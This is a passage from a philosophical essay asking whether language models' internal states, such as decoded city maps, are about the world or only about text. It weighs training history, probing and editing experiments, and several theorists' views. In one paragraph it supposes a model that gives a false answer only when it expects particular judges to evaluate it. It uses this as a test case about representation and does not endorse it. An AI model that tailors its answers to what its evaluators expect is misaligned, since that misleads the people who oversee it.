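In the octopus story, this would be like A repeatedly receiving two pieces of advice about coconuts and telling the octopus which one was true. The octopus would still receive only signals, but its success would now depend on facts about coconuts.

The formula, like the one for next-token prediction, contains only texts and their probabilities. The world affects training through the judges' choice of a over b, which depends on what the judges believe. If Poland's capital moved to Kraków and the judges had not heard, they would prefer "Warsaw", and training would make the model more confident in a falsehood. The same training history is therefore consistent with selecting states for accuracy about Poland and with selecting them for agreement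 with the judges. This also affects Williams's claim that human feedback gives a model the task of telling the truth.

A pupil whose teacher has outdated information is in a similar position, yet we do not say the pupil's beliefs are about the teacher's approval. So the possibility of mistaken judges cannot by itself rule out content about Poland. But the pupil can discover the teacher's mistake by looking at a new atlas or visiting the Polish parliament, while a model corrected only by the judges has no independent way to discover theirs. The case for content about Poland is stronger when judges check answers against sources than when they rely on their own impressions.

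Jumbly Grindrod objects that preference training is a relatively minor adjustment to a model that is already impressive, so it would be odd if it made the difference between having content and having none. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since simple organisms have states with content and a complex system might produce impressive output without any. This is a fair reply, but Grindrod's point matters for the decoded maps, because researchers recovered coordinates from Pythia and GPT-Neo, which learned only by predicting text. If preference training is the only source of content about the world, those coordinates are not about places.

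### Content from prediction alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière's second argument, which they offer more tentatively, could apply to such models. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. If 100 towns can each appear in 1,000 kinds of sentence, a model could store 100,000 separate facts about what comes next, or 100 locations and 1,000 rules for using them. The second method needs much less capacity, so training should favour states that track the towns. Those states would then have the function of carrying information about the towns, because carrying it improved prediction.

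Their main example is Othello-GPT, and they expect this kind of selection only in limited domains where the text provides the right learning signal. The example is of limited help because an internal board is hard to distinguish from a summary of the moves. Goldstein and Levinstein make a related point in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, where they describe the rules of Othello as a kind of language in which some moves are grammatical and others are not.

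Goldstein and Levinstein prefer an experiment by Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained networks on the output of systems with hidden states. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be in state A, where it prints 1 with probability 0.9, or state B, where it prints 1 with probability 0.3. If it prints 1, the probability of state A rises to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75

A network cannot determine the machine's state from the digits alone, but it can predict better by tracking the probability of each state. Shai and colleagues found that their networks' activations encoded these probabilities in an orderly geometric layout and also contained information about later outputs beyond what they needed to predict the next token.

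This is closer to perception than Othello is, because the input does not determine its hidden cause. It supports the claim that training on prediction can favour states that track causes. But the probabilities are still a function of the digits so far, so they could also be described as a summary of the text. Models also do not always learn the efficient solution. The taxi models trained on shortest routes chose legal turns almost every time, but their activations had no consistent state for most intersections. They predicted well enough without a good map, and a model may not need one to predict ordinary writing about cities either.

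In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) argues that the problem posed in *The Vector Grounding Problem* remains unsolved. Cojocariu agrees that only referential grounding links a representation directly to things in the world, so the disagreement is over whether language models have it. A sceptic can also object to the uranium example, because people who learn about uranium from books already have concepts of metal, weight and danger, which they acquired partly by handling and seeing things. If a system gets all its concepts from other people's words, the comparison with human learning may not hold.

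### Identical models with different histories

Søgaard raises a different problem for theories based on training history. Suppose a model is already so good at conversation that a round of training on human feedback changes none of its parameters. The models from before and after that round are then identical, but if human feedback gives a model content, only the later one has it. Søgaard considers it absurd that, once people upload and copy both models, only some of the copies would have content, although nobody could tell which by examining them.

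Coelho Mollo and Millière largely accept the consequence. They imagine a Swamp LLM, a network whose random starting parameters happen to equal those of a fully trained model. They hold that its states are about nothing, because no training selected them for anything, but that even brief further training could start to change this. They also consider a model trained only on prediction that ends up with the same parameters as one that also had preference training. It would have whatever content prediction can provide, but would lack the content that the other model got from preference training.

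The consequence is less strange in biology, where people commonly say that a heart has the function of pumping blood because past hearts survived by doing so. Søgaard's own case also doesn't clearly involve a difference in selection. Feedback that leaves parameters unchanged because the answers are already good could still be maintaining them, just as natural selection maintains a trait that no longer changes. It is still odd that a difference in content between the two models could explain only how each came to be that way, and not what either does next, since they behave identically in every situation.

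### What the probing evidence can establish

These theories put existing experiments on language models in a different light, because much of the evidence supports representation without indicating what it is of. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together suffice for a state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables reliable behaviour related to the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Yetman measures information by how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

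I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty left once Y is known. If a city is equally likely to be in any of four regions, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If the activations narrow this to two regions, 1 bit remains, so they carry 1 bit of information about the city's region. But they may carry as much or more information about which words usually accompany the city's name, so this condition cannot show whether the activations represent the region or those words.

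Yetman argues against the view that language models are enormous look-up tables, which store inputs with matching outputs. Othello-GPT still chose legal moves in openings left out of its training, which a plain look-up table could not do. Yetman therefore concludes that language models sometimes work by processing representations, but stays neutral on whether these are about text or the wider world. This is the right conclusion, because the evidence rules out memorisation but not more sophisticated representations of text.

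Goldstein and Levinstein go further, arguing that language models meet the leading theories' conditions for representation, including information, causal effect, structure and selection. They cite the editing experiments to answer the worry that a probe on Othello-GPT might work out the board itself. For structure, however, they rely on studies of colour words and directions that did not test whether the models exploit that structure. Theories like those of Williams and of Coelho Mollo and Millière require the same state to meet several conditions, so evidence about information from one model and about use from another does not establish representation in either.

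Millière and Buckner describe a test for misrepresentation that comes closer to combining the conditions. Suppose a model says that Lubumbashi, a city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo near the Zambian border, is in Zambia. If a probe also places the city in Zambia, a researcher can move the encoded location to the correct side of the border. If the model then names the right country, that is some evidence that the false internal location caused the false answer.

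The test presupposes a standard of correctness, as Millière and Buckner point out. If writers often mention Lubumbashi together with Zambian mining towns, the original state would be wrong about the city but accurate about the text. Calling it a misrepresentation assumes that the state is supposed to be about the city, and only a theory such as Williams's or Coelho Mollo and Millière's can justify that assumption.

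### Whether constancy and training history fit together

Schulte should agree with much of this, since he proposed his constancy condition as a supplement to theories of biological function, but he would not regard training history as sufficient. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to worry about exactly which content a state has, because they see theories of representation as scientific theories that explain behaviour. But the distality problem is a worry of this kind, and it is the point in dispute for text-only models.

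Constancy can help identify which states a history applies to. Preference training adjusts an entire network according to its answers. It might preserve one state that helps with questions about "Maputo" and another that helps with questions about "Lourenço Marques", without either state tracking the city under both names. A state that stays the same for both names and contributes to true answers about the city is more plausibly about the city. Dretske's idea supports the same conclusion, especially if the model can learn a new name for the city from the prompt and then use the same state.

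Constancy cannot separate truth from the judges' approval. Whenever training rewarded a true answer, a judge had also approved it, so approval was as constant as truth. Balthazar's brightest region poses the same difficulty for colour vision. Only cases where judges are wrong can separate truth from approval. Suppose a model's internal state kept the correct location after judges had repeatedly rewarded a false one, and the model gave the false answer only when it expected those judges to evaluate it. It would then be hard to maintain that the state was about their approval.

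Burge would resist more strongly, because he rejects attempts to derive accuracy from function. Rewarding true answers does not meet his complaint that usefulness is different from accuracy, because the training program treats a true answer only as one that lowers the loss, and only the judges are concerned with accuracy. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, observed that engineers also tune simple automatic controllers until they guide behaviour successfully. If a history of tuning is enough for content, a well-adjusted heating controller may have some. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they do not claim that content requires understanding or a mind. Burge would say it shows that the theory has missed what makes perception special.

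Yetman's account suggests a test that Burge might take more seriously. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder by many routes. An account of its nerves and muscles would need a different explanation for each route, but saying that the squirrel represents the feeder's location explains them all. The similar test for a model is whether a single change to a city's encoded location alters its answers about the city's climate, neighbours, time zone and the direction of flights to it, all in the way the new location implies. If so, the encoded location would explain many results together that would need separate explanations in terms of word associations. Burge requires accuracy conditions to do this kind of explanatory work, although he would still deny that the model perceives anything.

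### Where the theories agree and diverge

Søgaard, Williams and Coelho Mollo and Millière do not all discuss the same cases, but their theories have consequences for each of these.

| Case | Søgaard | Williams | Coelho Mollo and Millière |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decodable map that the model never uses | Not about places | Not about places | Not about places |
| A map that helps a model trained only to predict text | About places, at least in the weak sense | About places if the match to the world explains the success | Possibly about places, if geography is a suitable domain |
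| A map that helps a model after training that rewards true answers | About places, at least in the weak sense | About places if the match to the world explains the true answers | About places |
| A chance duplicate of that trained model | About places, as far as structure is concerned | Not about places | Not about places |

The theories agree on the first case because they all require more than a decodable layout. Experiments that change activations are therefore more important than the accuracy of any probe. For example, the sphere of stars that Berdnikov and Liokumovich recovered cannot count as a representation of the sky under any of these theories until someone shows that the models use it.

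Their disagreement over chance duplicates makes no practical difference, since nobody will ever find one. Their disagreement over models trained only to predict text matters much more, because Pythia and GPT-Neo, which contain the coordinates, were trained that way. For Williams, whether those coordinates represent the world depends on which match explains the models' success. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, it depends on whether predicting ordinary writing about places favours an accurate map over a large collection of associations, as predicting random taxi routes did but predicting the shortest routes did not.
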